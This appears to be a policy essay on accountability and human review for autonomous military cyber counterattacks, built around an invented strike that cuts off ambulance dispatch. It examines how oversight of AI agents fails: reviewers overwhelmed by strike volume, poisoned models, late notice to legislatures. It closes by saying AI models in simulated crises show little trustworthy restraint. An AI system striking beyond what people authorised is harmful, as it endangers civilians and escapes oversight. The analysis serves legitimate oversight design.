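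Gaeta's objection is weaker for software than for missiles, because engineers may update software in the middle of a war, and an engineer who changes the targeting rules of a system already in use is working on that conflict. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent and knowledge, which an engineer might have if they knew that an update would make the system attack dispatch servers. An engineer who forgot to connect the system to a register of civilian services would have neither.

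Engineers inside the chain of command are also subject to military discipline, and their superiors can be liable as commanders if the engineers commit a crime. A supplier's staff are usually outside that structure, so prosecutors would have to treat them as perpetrators or accomplices. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* warns companies that provide armed forces with cloud storage, cyber security or AI tools that people who purposefully facilitate a crime may be criminally responsible. A supplier that sells a system with a known weakness, hoping it will cause no harm, does not purposefully facilitate a crime. The ICC could not try the company itself, because it can try only natural persons.

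Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires States to review new weapons, but it sets no penalty for anyone. Gaeta suggests that if this duty also bound the individuals who develop and acquire weapons, a serious failure to check one could become a crime, though she says the idea still needs study. That crime would cover the people who approved the general's system without asking what it could recognise.

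National law on fraud and contracts may be more useful, because a supplier that lied about the system's safeguards could be liable under it in either version of the case, even if no one proves a war crime.

### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish carelessness that a war crimes court cannot. Under article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, a service member is guilty of dereliction if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through neglect. British service law similarly makes it an offence to perform a duty negligently. Neither offence requires a war crime, an armed conflict or a victim, so they cover both versions of the invented case.

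The prosecutor must, however, identify a duty. For the first strike, the duty could come from a regulation requiring the general to have the system reviewed, to limit its targets or to re-examine the order at intervals. If no such rule existed and higher headquarters had approved the order, the charge would be weak. The charge is easier to support for the second strike, because a commander who learns that a weapon may have hit the wrong target has an obvious duty to look into it, and the general let nineteen minutes pass. A duty officer who saw the message and did nothing could face the same charge.

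Discipline has drawbacks as a form of accountability. The military decides whether to use it, the penalties can be light, and foreign victims have little say. In October 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The ambulance strike would probably also lead to discipline without criminal charges.

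### The State

The case against the State avoids most of these problems of proving what people knew or intended. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of the Liivoja and Väljataga collection, explains that the general law of State responsibility does not require fault. Intention matters only if the rule the State broke requires it, and the rule on sovereignty does not. The conduct of the armed forces counts as the State's own, even when they exceed their instructions, unless they act in a purely private capacity.

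Haataja argues that a program's effects are still attributable to the State whose officials used it, even when those effects were unforeseen. He gives the example of Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest in which software attacked and defended computers without human help. Its strategic decisions often surprised its developers, but they had set its goal and the techniques it could use. In his view, autonomy changes how people control software but does not end that control. A State also could not avoid attribution by making the software a legal person under its own law, since people would still have created it.

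Gaeta reaches the same result by a different argument, in reply to the legal scholar Bérénice Boutin. Boutin holds that a State is responsible for a breach only if some human conduct caused it. In her view, there is enough human conduct when an operator could override the system, because leaders authorised it and set its limits. When nobody can intervene after activation, she considers the link to human conduct too weak and would instead treat the system as something acting under the State's direction or control.

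Gaeta objects that the decision to deploy is the same in both situations, so it cannot be enough in one and too little in the other. Gaeta's more basic objection is that attribution does not depend on causation. A State can act only through people, and international law determines whose acts count as its own. If soldiers use a weapon while performing a State function, the attack is the State's, whatever went wrong inside the weapon. Even Boutin would hold the State responsible for both of the general's strikes, so the two disagree only about the reasoning.

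The answer could differ if a company ran the system. Haataja explains that the company's acts would be attributable to the State if national law gave the company governmental authority, or if it acted on the State's instructions or under its effective control. If the company added ransomware to extort money for itself, that act would not be attributable to the State.

Attributing the counterattack to a State does not by itself establish that the State breached the law. Jain thinks the wartime rule against attacking civilians allows for reasonable mistakes but not negligent ones. Gaeta thinks an attack on civilians breaches the rule even if the mistake was honest and reasonable. Jain's more lenient view would do little to help the general's State if a feasible search would have revealed the ambulance service.

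A responsible State must end the breach and make full reparation. In the peacetime version, that would mean restoring the server, compensating the third State for the deaths and other losses, and perhaps formally apologising. The families would normally depend on their own government to bring the claim. In wartime, article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a State responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. After the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, a claims commission awarded Ethiopia US$1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* points out that the commission held Eritrea responsible even though no one oversaw the mines after Eritrea laid them. The general's order is similar, because it too can kill long after anyone last made a decision about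 it.

Such claims are rare, partly because of secrecy. Gaeta notes that States have no precise duty to disclose how they conduct military operations. She fears they will also say that nobody can explain what their software did, leaving outsiders unable to establish what happened or why. The third State would first have to prove who disabled its server. According to Just Security, perpetrators hide their tracks and the evidence may lie in several countries. The third State's investigators might also hesitate to reveal how they identified the perpetrator. Even if the evidence is good, an international court can usually hear the case only if both States have accepted its jurisdiction.

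The table shows how far each route reaches, assuming that the wartime strikes were unlawful.

| Route | Peacetime version | Wartime, first strike | Wartime, second strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| General as perpetrator | Ordinary homicide law only | Fails at the ICC; possible where recklessness is enough | Stronger if the message revealed the harm, but still doubtful at the ICC |
| Programmers and suppliers | National law on fraud, contracts or negligence | War crime only with intent and knowledge, or purposeful help | The same |
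| Military discipline | Both strikes, if there was a duty | Neglect in signing or reviewing the order | Failure to act on the message |
| The State | Reparation to the third State for both strikes | Reparation to the enemy State | Reparation to the enemy State |

### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that these difficulties follow from the nature of autonomous machines and that better laws cannot remove them. Andreas Matthias introduced the argument in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in 2007. It runs as follows:

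1. A person can justly answer for a harm only if they could have controlled or foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns or chooses for itself will sometimes cause harm that nobody could have controlled or foreseen.
3. Neither its maker nor its user can justly answer for that harm.
4. The machine cannot answer for it either, since punishing a machine makes no sense.
5. Therefore nobody can justly answer for it.

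According to Gaeta's summary, Matthias concluded that society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines and their benefits. Sparrow added the premise that fighting a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

The third step is the weakest. People can be held responsible for creating a risk without foreseeing exactly how it will turn out, and the risk in the general's order was foreseeable even if the particular strike was not. The argument works better for a system that its makers tested thoroughly and its users confined carefully, but that still failed in a way nobody could have expected. In that case, though, there may be no one to blame, as there may be no one to blame for an ordinary accident.

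In his reply, Jain treats part of the gap as a problem of proof, which courts can reduce by inferring what a commander must have known. That helps in flagrant cases, such as when a commander keeps using a system that has already hit several hospitals, but not with the first strike. He also suggests that the greater obstacle may be political, because it is difficult to prosecute members of the armed forces of technologically advanced States. Governments have so far shown little interest in applying international criminal law, and Just Security reports that only Austria has mentioned it in its published position on cyberspace.

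In the remaining cases, Jain would hold the State responsible. He argues that if a soldier's state of mind falls well short of what the crime requires, a conviction would be inappropriate as well as impossible. Such failures often come from poor training, faulty development or a military's misreading of the law. After NATO mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee that reviewed the campaign traced the error to a flawed targeting process and did not favour prosecuting the pilots or senior leaders.

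This answers the lawyer's worry better than Sparrow's. Compensation helps victims, but taxpayers pay for it, and the officer who signed the order may lose nothing. It also deters little if secrecy prevents most claims.

A new offence of reckless deployment would hold individuals responsible for the risk they create. It could punish a commander who knowingly releases a system that poses a serious and unjustified danger to civilians, whether or not the commander expects a particular strike to go wrong. The idea has some precedent, since the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness. The offence would cover both versions of the invented case if national law also applied it in peacetime.

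Its drafters would have to protect officers who relied on honest but mistaken test results, or commanders might refuse even well-designed systems. They would also have to decide whether to cover commanders who didn't know of the risk. Recklessness usually means being aware of a risk and taking it anyway. If the general had never asked or been told what else the servers did, the general would have been negligent rather than reckless. A court could then convict over the first strike only if the offence also covered negligence, and governments rejected even recklessness as the general standard when they drafted article 30.

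## Notice to legislatures and oversight bodies

A legislature can question a general without first proving a crime, but it has to know that something happened. Because most cyber operations are secret, it usually depends on the military to tell it. Many laws therefore let the executive act first and report within a fixed time, so it is normal for a report to arrive after a strike.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

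Section 395 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in December 2017, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers in writing within 48 hours after any "sensitive military cyber operation". Congress had set the same deadline for other kinds of operation a year earlier, in the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* (2016).

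An offensive or defensive cyber operation is sensitive if it meets all of these conditions:

- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend it to have a cyber effect on a country or foreign terrorist organisation with which they are not in hostilities, or not in hostilities that the United States has publicly acknowledged.
- Somebody has determined that it carries a medium or high level of a listed risk (collateral effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, or unintended detection), or the Secretary considers notice appropriate.

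If the general in the invented case is American, the first strike in the peacetime version should qualify as sensitive, but only because people died. Planners normally rate the risks before an operation, and nobody rated this one. A plan written for the standing order might have rated the collateral risk as low, because the planners did not know about the ambulance server. The definition also covers operations determined to "result in" medium or high collateral effects, and the deaths would meet that test once the military learned of them. A strike that cut off a small foreign business might never be reported to the committees. The Secretary could close this gap without a new law by treating every autonomous strike outside the military's own networks as sensitive.

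The word "operation" is also ambiguous. If each strike is an operation, the first notice is due 48 hours after 02:14. A military lawyer could argue instead that the whole deployment under the standing order is one operation, in which case the 48 hours might not start until the order ended. That reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, but the text does not exclude it.

In the wartime version, section 395 does not apply if the United States has acknowledged the hostilities. Section 396 might apply, because it requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon and a military department has approved it for that use under international law. Read literally, section 396 does not cover an unreviewed tool, although Congress has more reason to hear about one. Section 394 also requires the Secretary to brief the same committees every quarter on all military operations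 in cyberspace. That briefing should cover both strikes in either version, though perhaps months after they happen.

Section 395 gives the committees no vote, but they can question officials, hold hearings, change the law or refuse funding. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, notes that legislators hesitate to cut funds for troops who are already fighting, and can more easily condemn an action that ended quickly and put few troops abroad. An automated strike fits that description. But the committees must keep classified information in the notice secret, so members may be able to say little in public.

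The notice deadline is also long compared with the speed of the system. The two strikes in the invented case are 36 minutes apart, and at that rate the system could launch about 80 more before notice of the first was due.

### War powers and weapons waivers

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The report starts a 60-day period, after which the President must normally withdraw the forces unless Congress authorises them to stay. Deeks thinks the Resolution clearly does not cover most cyber operations, because Congress wrote it for the deployment of troops. Successive administrations have also held that the President needs advance authorisation only for something close to full-scale war. A strike on a server is unlikely to meet that threshold, because it puts almost no American lives at risk.

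In 2015 Jensen proposed extending the notice requirement to military capabilities, including cyber tools, whose effects violate another State's sovereignty. Deeks worries that this would cover too many operations and expects that a President would veto it. The proposal would also make the duty to report depend on what counts as a breach of sovereignty, which governments have not settled.

Congress recently added a different kind of notice. Section 130g, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any waiver of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the system and how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

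This notice concerns a permission rather than a strike, so it can arrive before anyone is hurt. If a similar duty had applied to the general's standing order, the committees would have known about the order about four months before the malware struck. But the directive currently excludes cyberspace capabilities, so the general needed no waiver and Congress would have received no notice. Section 130g also covers any successor to the directive, so an update that included cyber systems would extend the duty to waivers for them.

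### Deeks on democratic control

Deeks argues that autonomous cyber tools will further weaken legislative control over going to war, which is already weak. When a legislature has a say beforehand, the government must produce evidence for going to war, and the delay may keep the country out of a bad one. To exercise this control, legislators need information, enough expertise to understand it, and time.

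Autonomous cyber tools make legislative oversight harder. Budget laws do not describe every weapon, so legislators may not know that a system exists. Congress needed months to get access even to NSPM-13, the memorandum on who approves cyber operations. Members who do see the details may not understand the risks. Once the military has switched on a system that acts in less than a second, nobody can consult Congress about a particular strike. Oversight afterwards is also harder, because there is no war zone for journalists to visit and investigators may struggle to reconstruct why machine-learning software acted as it did.

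Deeks is most concerned about cyber exchanges that could turn into armed conflict, and scholars disagree about how likely that is. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan note that States have seldom escalated in cyberspace, perhaps because a State that wants to hit back often lacks the right tool at the time. Deeks replies that autonomy removes some of these restraints. Software may find a way in faster than people can, and a government cannot easily signal its intentions through a strike it did not plan. Two automated systems might also set each other off, as trading programs have done in stock-market "flash crashes", and an outside State could provoke such a clash on purpose. This is a prediction, but her case for oversight does not depend on it, because a legislature has reason to ask about the ambulance server even if the third State never retaliates.

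She expects defence ministries to gain influence within the executive at the expense of foreign and justice ministries. But she also sees how the opposite could happen, because engineers have to settle many questions before they switch a system on. That gives diplomats and civilian lawyers a chance to take part in decisions that commanders would otherwise make alone in the field.

Some of her proposals apply before a strike and others after it. Legislatures that accept such tools should set out in law where the military may use them, against whom, and with what foreseeable effects. They could require reversible effects, software whose output people can interpret, and hard stops on escalation. She suggests that legislators watch the military's tests and ask where it has already gained access to foreign networks for later use. Asking about this access responds to a gap in oversight, since *The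 Bloody Nose* (Ali, 2019) argues that section 395 leaves oversight of some preparatory cyber operations unchanged. An independent commission with security clearances could review the technology for legislators who cannot judge it themselves.

She would have the 48-hour reports after a strike also go to the intelligence and foreign affairs committees, and would require these reports for operations against any State, not only the four named in section 1642.

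One objection is that legislators are poor judges of technology. Deeks accepts much of this, citing a 2016 Senate proposal on encryption that critics thought its sponsors did not understand. But she replies that legislators need not read code to decide which countries a system may strike or how much harm is tolerable. She also concedes that a law permitting automatic responses only against named States might encourage others to disguise their attacks as coming from those States. Another objection is delay. Agencies under President Obama spent so long arguing over cyber operations that the military could not count on a timely answer. Agreeing on responses in advance would avoid most of that delay, but it would mean judging cases that nobody has yet seen.

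The proposals that apply before a strike are more valuable than those for reporting afterwards. A law can limit what the software may strike, but sending a report with little detail to more committees does not make it more informative.

### Japan's approval before the event

Japan's active cyber defence law, in force since October, generally requires prior approval and allows later notice only as an exception. The servers involved are usually foreign. According to 内閣官房国家サイバー統括室's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), an overview by the national cybersecurity office, 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses.

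The detailed rules are in the Cabinet Secretariat's bill, *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, which adds an article 6-2 to Japan's law on police powers. A specially designated officer may delete malicious data on a computer involved in an attack, or take similar steps, if there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. The officer must first obtain the independent oversight commission's approval and, for a computer that may be abroad, consult the foreign minister through the head of the National Police Agency.

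The same officer may go ahead without the commission's approval if there is no time to get it. The bill's main example is a computer sending traffic that seriously disrupts, or threatens to disrupt, an important system. Even then, the officer acts under the command of the police chief or, in the military, the defence minister, and cannot invoke urgency independently. The exception covers only the commission's approval, and the text contains no similar exception to the duty to consult the foreign minister. Guidelines that the National Security Council adopted after the law passed, 国家安全保障会議's *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), list that consultation among the steps to follow.

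After an urgent measure, the officer must notify the commission promptly, but the bill doesn't specify a number of hours. The commission then checks whether the measure met the legal conditions, including the claim that there was no time to seek approval first, and recommends corrective steps to the officer's superiors if it finds them necessary. The article gives the commission no power to reverse the measure or punish anyone. Its influence comes mainly from its ability to refuse approval next time.

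The military follows the same procedure, which extends to attacks on the Self-Defense Forces' own systems and those of US forces in Japan, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* explains. For attacks on other important computers, the prime minister must give an order, a narrow standing delegation that specifies the attack, the computers to protect, the measures and the period.

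The guidelines are meant to recover some of the lost speed. Before any action against foreign servers, the National Security Council discusses a policy for dealing with the attacker, typically one running a long campaign. Ministries then coordinate in advance so that officers can act quickly within the policy. The ministers responsible for the police and the military report back to the council on what their people did. These steps may cut the response time from days to hours, but they could hardly allow a strike 40 seconds after an unexpected attack.

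There is little experience to judge the law by. The commission has existed only since April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Launches Active Cyberdefense Program*. Its head, Hiroko Kondo, formerly ran the Sapporo High Court, The Straits Times reports. According to Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始*, the police are to handle most attacks and work with the military on the gravest, and the monitoring of communications that should help find attackers starts only in autumn 2027. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used the power, let alone invoked urgency.

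Germany requires more than notice. Deeks explains that the government normally needs parliament's approval before it deploys the armed forces abroad for non-defensive purposes. In imminent danger it may act alone, but it must then promptly seek approval. Because parliament can refuse, ministers have a reason to prepare a good explanation. However, the rule applies only to deployments, and a cyber strike may not involve one.

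### Who can explain the strike

In all these systems, late notice still provides accountability because the person who decided knew of the action at the time and can answer the overseer's questions afterwards. A Japanese officer who bypasses the commission can explain why there seemed to be no time, and the commission can test that reason against the facts. A German minister can say what the government believed when it sent the troops.

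The general's case is different because the general also learned of the counterattack afterwards. The general can report what happened, but has no reasons of their own for choosing that server because they never considered it. The Secretary, who must notify Congress, is one step further removed. The committees would receive only a description of what happened, in a format designed for reporting decisions.

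A report of a counterattack normally includes a claim that the counterattack was justified, and somebody has to take responsibility for that claim. Legislatures find it useful when ministers report air crashes and power failures that nobody chose, but those reports include no such claim.

Software records of a counterattack do not give the committees a person they can question about whether the reasons were good enough, and who stands to lose a command if they were not. Good records would still help investigators. AI systems in 2026 can write a clear account of why they chose a target, and Deeks suggests that a transparent algorithm might be easier to audit than a human being.

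A report signed by a named official can still be inaccurate if the official does not understand the system. In 2013 the US Director of National Intelligence disclosed that the government had misdescribed a telephone surveillance programme to the court that supervised it. He said the misstatements were unintentional and resulted partly from the complexity of the technology and the lack of a shared understanding of it within the National Security Agency.

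### What the general could report within 48 hours

Assume again that the general is American, the case is the peacetime one, and the first notice is due at 02:14 two nights later. By then the general could have read the system's records and spoken to the engineers, but analysts would probably still be working on attribution.

| Question from a committee | Truthful answer for the first strike | Truthful answer for the second strike |
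|---|---|---|
| Who chose the server? | The system, under an order the general had signed five months earlier | The same |
| Who attacked the network? | The hostile State, according to the system; analysts have not confirmed it | The same |
| What harm to others did anyone expect? | Nobody made an estimate | Nobody made an estimate, even after the 02:31 message |
| Why did nobody seek approval? | The order did not require it | The order did not require it, and the general did not suspend it |
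| What harm followed? | A region lost ambulance dispatch and people died; the number may change | Whatever investigators have found so far |

The usual language of such reports would make these answers misleading. A notice that the command had "assessed the server as hostile and responded proportionately" would lead readers to assume that a person had weighed the harm, so the general could not honestly sign it. An honest notice would say that the software disabled a server in a third State, that nobody had checked who else used it, and that the general learned of the strike about sixteen minutes later.

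The general can speak with authority about the order, including why it set so few limits, what the tests had shown and why it was still in force after five months. Section 395 does not expressly require this information, but a committee could ask for it. The committee could also examine the general's decision about the second strike, because the general had nineteen minutes to stop the system and can say what they did in that time.

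Congress could get these answers sooner by requiring notice of the standing order itself, on the model of section 130g. The general would then have had to explain the missing limits to Congress within a month of signing the order, when it could still have insisted on them.

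## Building human review into a fast counterattack

Each limit missing from the general's order would have required a human decision before the first strike or between the first strike and the second. Militaries resist such limits mainly because people are slow. That objection is much stronger for blocking an attack on one's own network than for disabling a server abroad.

### The argument from speed

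A defender who waits for human approval falls further behind with every exchange against an attacker who lets AI find weaknesses and choose the next move without approval. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, an Army deputy chief of staff, said the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries act at machine speed, according to TechRadar's *US Army's AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber, warned in September that AI is shortening attacks to minutes (Bennet, 2026, *Air Force Officials Warn AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines to Minutes*). Sutton told Congress in April that those who adopt AI first will gain an advantage over "fast followers".

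Brian Hermann, who buys cyber tools for the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants AI to make some defensive decisions immediately. He told MeriTalk that the military can't rely only on automation that "has to have the man in the loop".

*The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that AI can cut the time needed to observe and make sense of an attack to almost nothing, but cannot speed up a person's decision. The article cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026.

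The Army built its April exercise with technology executives around the same fear. According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war against US military networks. The enemy's AI launches one salvo after another and adapts each to the Army's defences. The exercise was a seminar in which each executive suggested responses and officers asked questions, so it shows what worries the Army but not whether automated responses work better than human ones.

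Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, came away with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. He said one of the most important was a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how much risk AI agents may take on in different situations. Pugh, the Army's cyber adviser, suggested that the military might accept more risk in a conflict than in peacetime.

That is reasonable, because delay can do more harm in war. But a scale that runs only from peace to war would loosen control over strikes abroad and firewall blocks at the same time. The scale also needs to account for whose computer the agent would affect.

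### Why a strike abroad can usually wait

Most of this evidence concerns the defender's own network. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that, according to officials, the April exercise was about protecting Army systems, not using AI offensively. Hermann was also talking about defence. The Zero Day Clock shows that defenders must fix flaws faster, which they can do without disabling anyone else's server.

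Even a strong advocate of faster cyber operations proposes a standard measured in minutes rather than seconds. In *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is*, Neslony (2026), who has more than 20 years of experience in military cyber operations, complains that operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. He proposes a standard of 30 minutes or less. His example is a kidnapped aid worker whom special forces had to locate before her captors moved her. In the invented case, 30 minutes from the start of the attack would have ended at 02:44, six minutes before the second strike.

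Neslony also explains that offensive operations take so long because they depend on a foothold in the target's network, such as a stolen password or hidden software, and footholds are fragile and slow to prepare. If the military already has one, somebody chose that target earlier and had time to ask who else used the network. AI agents that can break in within seconds would remove much of the preparation, and with it the time people now have to ask that question.

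Roberto Baldoni, the founding head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, argues in an article for CEPA, a policy research centre, that defensive agents should be allowed to block connections and isolate systems almost instantly within their own network, under limits that governments set beforehand. They would need government authorisation to enter the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country.

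The case for striking abroad within seconds is strongest when isolating the network under attack would cause the harm the attacker wants. Suppose one server directs thousands of hijacked computers to flood a headquarters with traffic during a battle. Isolating the headquarters would stop the flood, but it would also stop the headquarters from sending orders. A commander who expects such an attack can examine the likely control servers beforehand and approve strikes on them. The general's case was different because the malware was already inside his network, and isolating the network could have limited the damage.

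### Eight forms of review

The table compares eight ways to involve a person. It assumes that software keeps isolating infected machines, so any delay affects only strikes outside the network. The times are illustrative.

| Form of review | What the person decides | Time to decide | Delay to a strike | First strike (02:14) | Second strike (02:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved target list | Which machines the system may strike | Days or weeks | None for listed machines; no strike on others | Stopped unless listed | Stopped unless listed |
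| Limit on effect | The worst effect allowed | Days | None | Shorter outage | Shorter outage |
| Expiry date | Whether to renew the order | Days | None while in force | Stopped by a 90-day limit unless renewed | The same |
| Approval outside own networks | Whether to launch this strike | Minutes or hours | The time taken to decide | Stopped if unknown users mean refusal | The same |
| Veto period | Whether to object | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Stopped only if someone objects | The same |
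| Duty officer | Whether to approve, refuse or suspend | Minutes | None, unless strikes need approval | Stopped only if strikes need approval | Could have been stopped from 02:15 |
| Halt after one strike | Whether to allow another | As long as needed | None for the first strike | Not stopped | Stopped until someone renews authority |
| Records | What went wrong and what to change | Days or weeks | Almost none | Not stopped | Not stopped |

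### Decisions before an attack

To build an *approved target list*, intelligence staff and lawyers study who owns each machine, how valuable it is to the enemy and who else uses it. The commander then decides whether to list the machine. Staff who had studied the ambulance server properly would have found the dispatch service and left the server off. The system cannot strike a server that nobody has studied, which limits its coverage. The list also goes out of date quickly, so each entry needs a review date.

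Brigadier General Reid Novotny, US Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that existing military rules cover the risk to civilian infrastructure. If his command trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, "we know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". That is plausible for a planned campaign but less so for a counterattack, where the attacker largely determines which server the software finds. A list of forbidden targets has the same weakness, because it protects only the services that someone has already identified.

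A *limit on effect* requires the commander to decide how much harm to accept if the system hits the wrong machine. Engineers can say how long each effect lasts, and the services that use a server can say how long they could manage without it. With a limit of ten minutes, ambulance dispatch would have been back by about 02:25. Somebody might still have died in those ten minutes, and the attacker also gets the server back when the time is up. But a person can use that time to find out what the server does and decide whether to extend the interruption.

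An *expiry date* makes the commander look at the order again, with test results, a list of software updates and reports of any mistakes. This doesn't slow the counterattack unless the order lapses during a crisis, which the commander can avoid by starting the review a few weeks early. A commander could still sign again without considering the evidence, so a useful renewal form would include specific questions, such as whether the system can recognise a server that civilians depend on.

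### Decisions during an attack

*Approval for any strike outside the defender's own networks* brings in a human where other people's computers are at risk. The officer needs to know why the system attributed the attack to this server, which country the server is in, who else uses it and what a strike would achieve that isolation would not. Identifying the other users may take the longest, and sometimes it won't be possible in time. The rule should therefore forbid a strike when the other users are unknown. That would have protected the ambulance server even if the officer didn't know that ambulances depended on it.

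Novotny told Axios that Cyber Command would never release a tool without a human in the loop. His promise leaves unclear whether a person must approve each strike or only start the system.

A *veto period* gives the watching officer the same information, but the strike goes ahead unless someone objects. The difference matters most when there are too many proposals to examine. Suppose an officer needs five minutes for each one and so can examine 12 an hour. If the system proposes 60 strikes an hour, 48 go unexamined. Those 48 go ahead under a veto rule but wait under an approval rule. An enemy could cause that overload on purpose by launching many attacks at once, as in the Army's scenario. A veto period is therefore better suited to measures on the defender's own network, which administrators can usually reverse.

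A duty officer with delegated authority can act without waiting for a general. Neslony models this role on the joint terminal attack controller, a trained specialist who accompanies ground troops and can call in airstrikes. Senior commanders set the rules in advance, and the controller acts within them without asking again. Neslony wants cyber operators to have similar authority, though headquarters would still approve some operations.

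The main cost is staff. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before leave or training. In the invented case, a duty officer who only watched would have been too late to stop the first strike but could have suspended outside strikes well before the second.

Unlike the air controller, who is with the troops and has sources of information besides the aircraft, the duty officer may see only what the system reports. Hermann worries that an enemy could poison an AI system and so distort its response, and Sutton says that AI models can be compromised at every stage of their supply chain. The officer therefore needs an independent source, such as an intelligence analyst on the telephone. Officers also need to be able to refuse without risking their careers, or most will approve whatever the system proposes.

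### Decisions after a strike

With an *automatic halt after the first strike*, the system loses its authority to act outside its own network until a named person renews it. That person would have a report of what the first strike hit and what is still unknown about it. In the invented case, the general's silence after 02:31 allowed the second strike. A halt would have blocked that strike until someone renewed the authority, even if the message had been too vague to alarm anyone. This is the least disruptive remedy for the second strike because it does not slow the first. It also helps a commander meet the duty to prevent further crimes.

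An enemy could provoke the system into using its one strike on a decoy, and an attack from 20 servers may require more than one. The commander could allow more, but each extra strike would rest on the same unchecked reasoning. The limit must also cover all strikes since the last human renewal, rather than apply separately to each attack. Otherwise the software could treat the server at 02:50 as part of a new attack and restart the count.

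*Records* let investigators reconstruct a decision that was too fast for anyone to follow. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that transparency then depends on auditors, who work from logs, the state of the model and network data. A separate article in The Cipher Brief advises Pentagon buyers to reject any supplier whose agent uses "proprietary reasoning" that is hard to audit, and to require software that logs why it chose one action over another. For the general's system, investigators would want to know whether it had evaluated isolation alone as an option. Keeping records barely slows the system, and although the records would not have stopped either strike, the next commander can read them before renewing the order.

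### Patriot and the person who approves

A person's approval may add little, as the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles show. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. According to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, they also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two of these eleven shootdowns.

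According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that crews should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors.

A person was involved in at least one of the two Patriot cases. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the American aircraft as shot down "upon approval to fire". An Army briefing helps explain why approval might not have been enough. Operators had trained for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking aircraft had faded (Government Executive, 2003, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*). A cyber duty officer who almost never has to refuse a strike could lose the habit in the same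 way. Commanders could guard against this by regularly inserting wrong strike proposals into exercises.

### Experiments on automation bias

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, for automation bias, or excessive trust in a machine's advice (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

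Participants saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. To measure automation bias, the researchers used the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer themselves. Across all these trials, including those where the advice was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the analysis was limited to wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

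Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. According to Kahn and colleagues, this also happened in 1988, when the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the airliner down. Human review can therefore introduce errors as well as catch them. However, wrongly refusing a strike abroad usually does less harm than wrongly approving one, as long as isolation is containing the attack.

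The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source had been thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the claim is true, but dangerous if a supplier has exaggerated the testing.

The results are encouraging, but participants had an easier task than a duty officer on a night shift. They could see the aircraft, and they formed their own view before seeing the system's. A duty officer usually cannot see who is behind an attack, and the software's conclusion may be the first thing on the screen. A military could copy the experiment's sequence by showing the officer the evidence and asking for a provisional judgement before revealing the system's.

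Whether the reviewers know the work also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks similar to their real job.

### How AI models behave in simulated crises

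Experiments with AI models in simulated nuclear crises give a military little reason to trust the software's own restraint over human review, even if people are unreliable reviewers.

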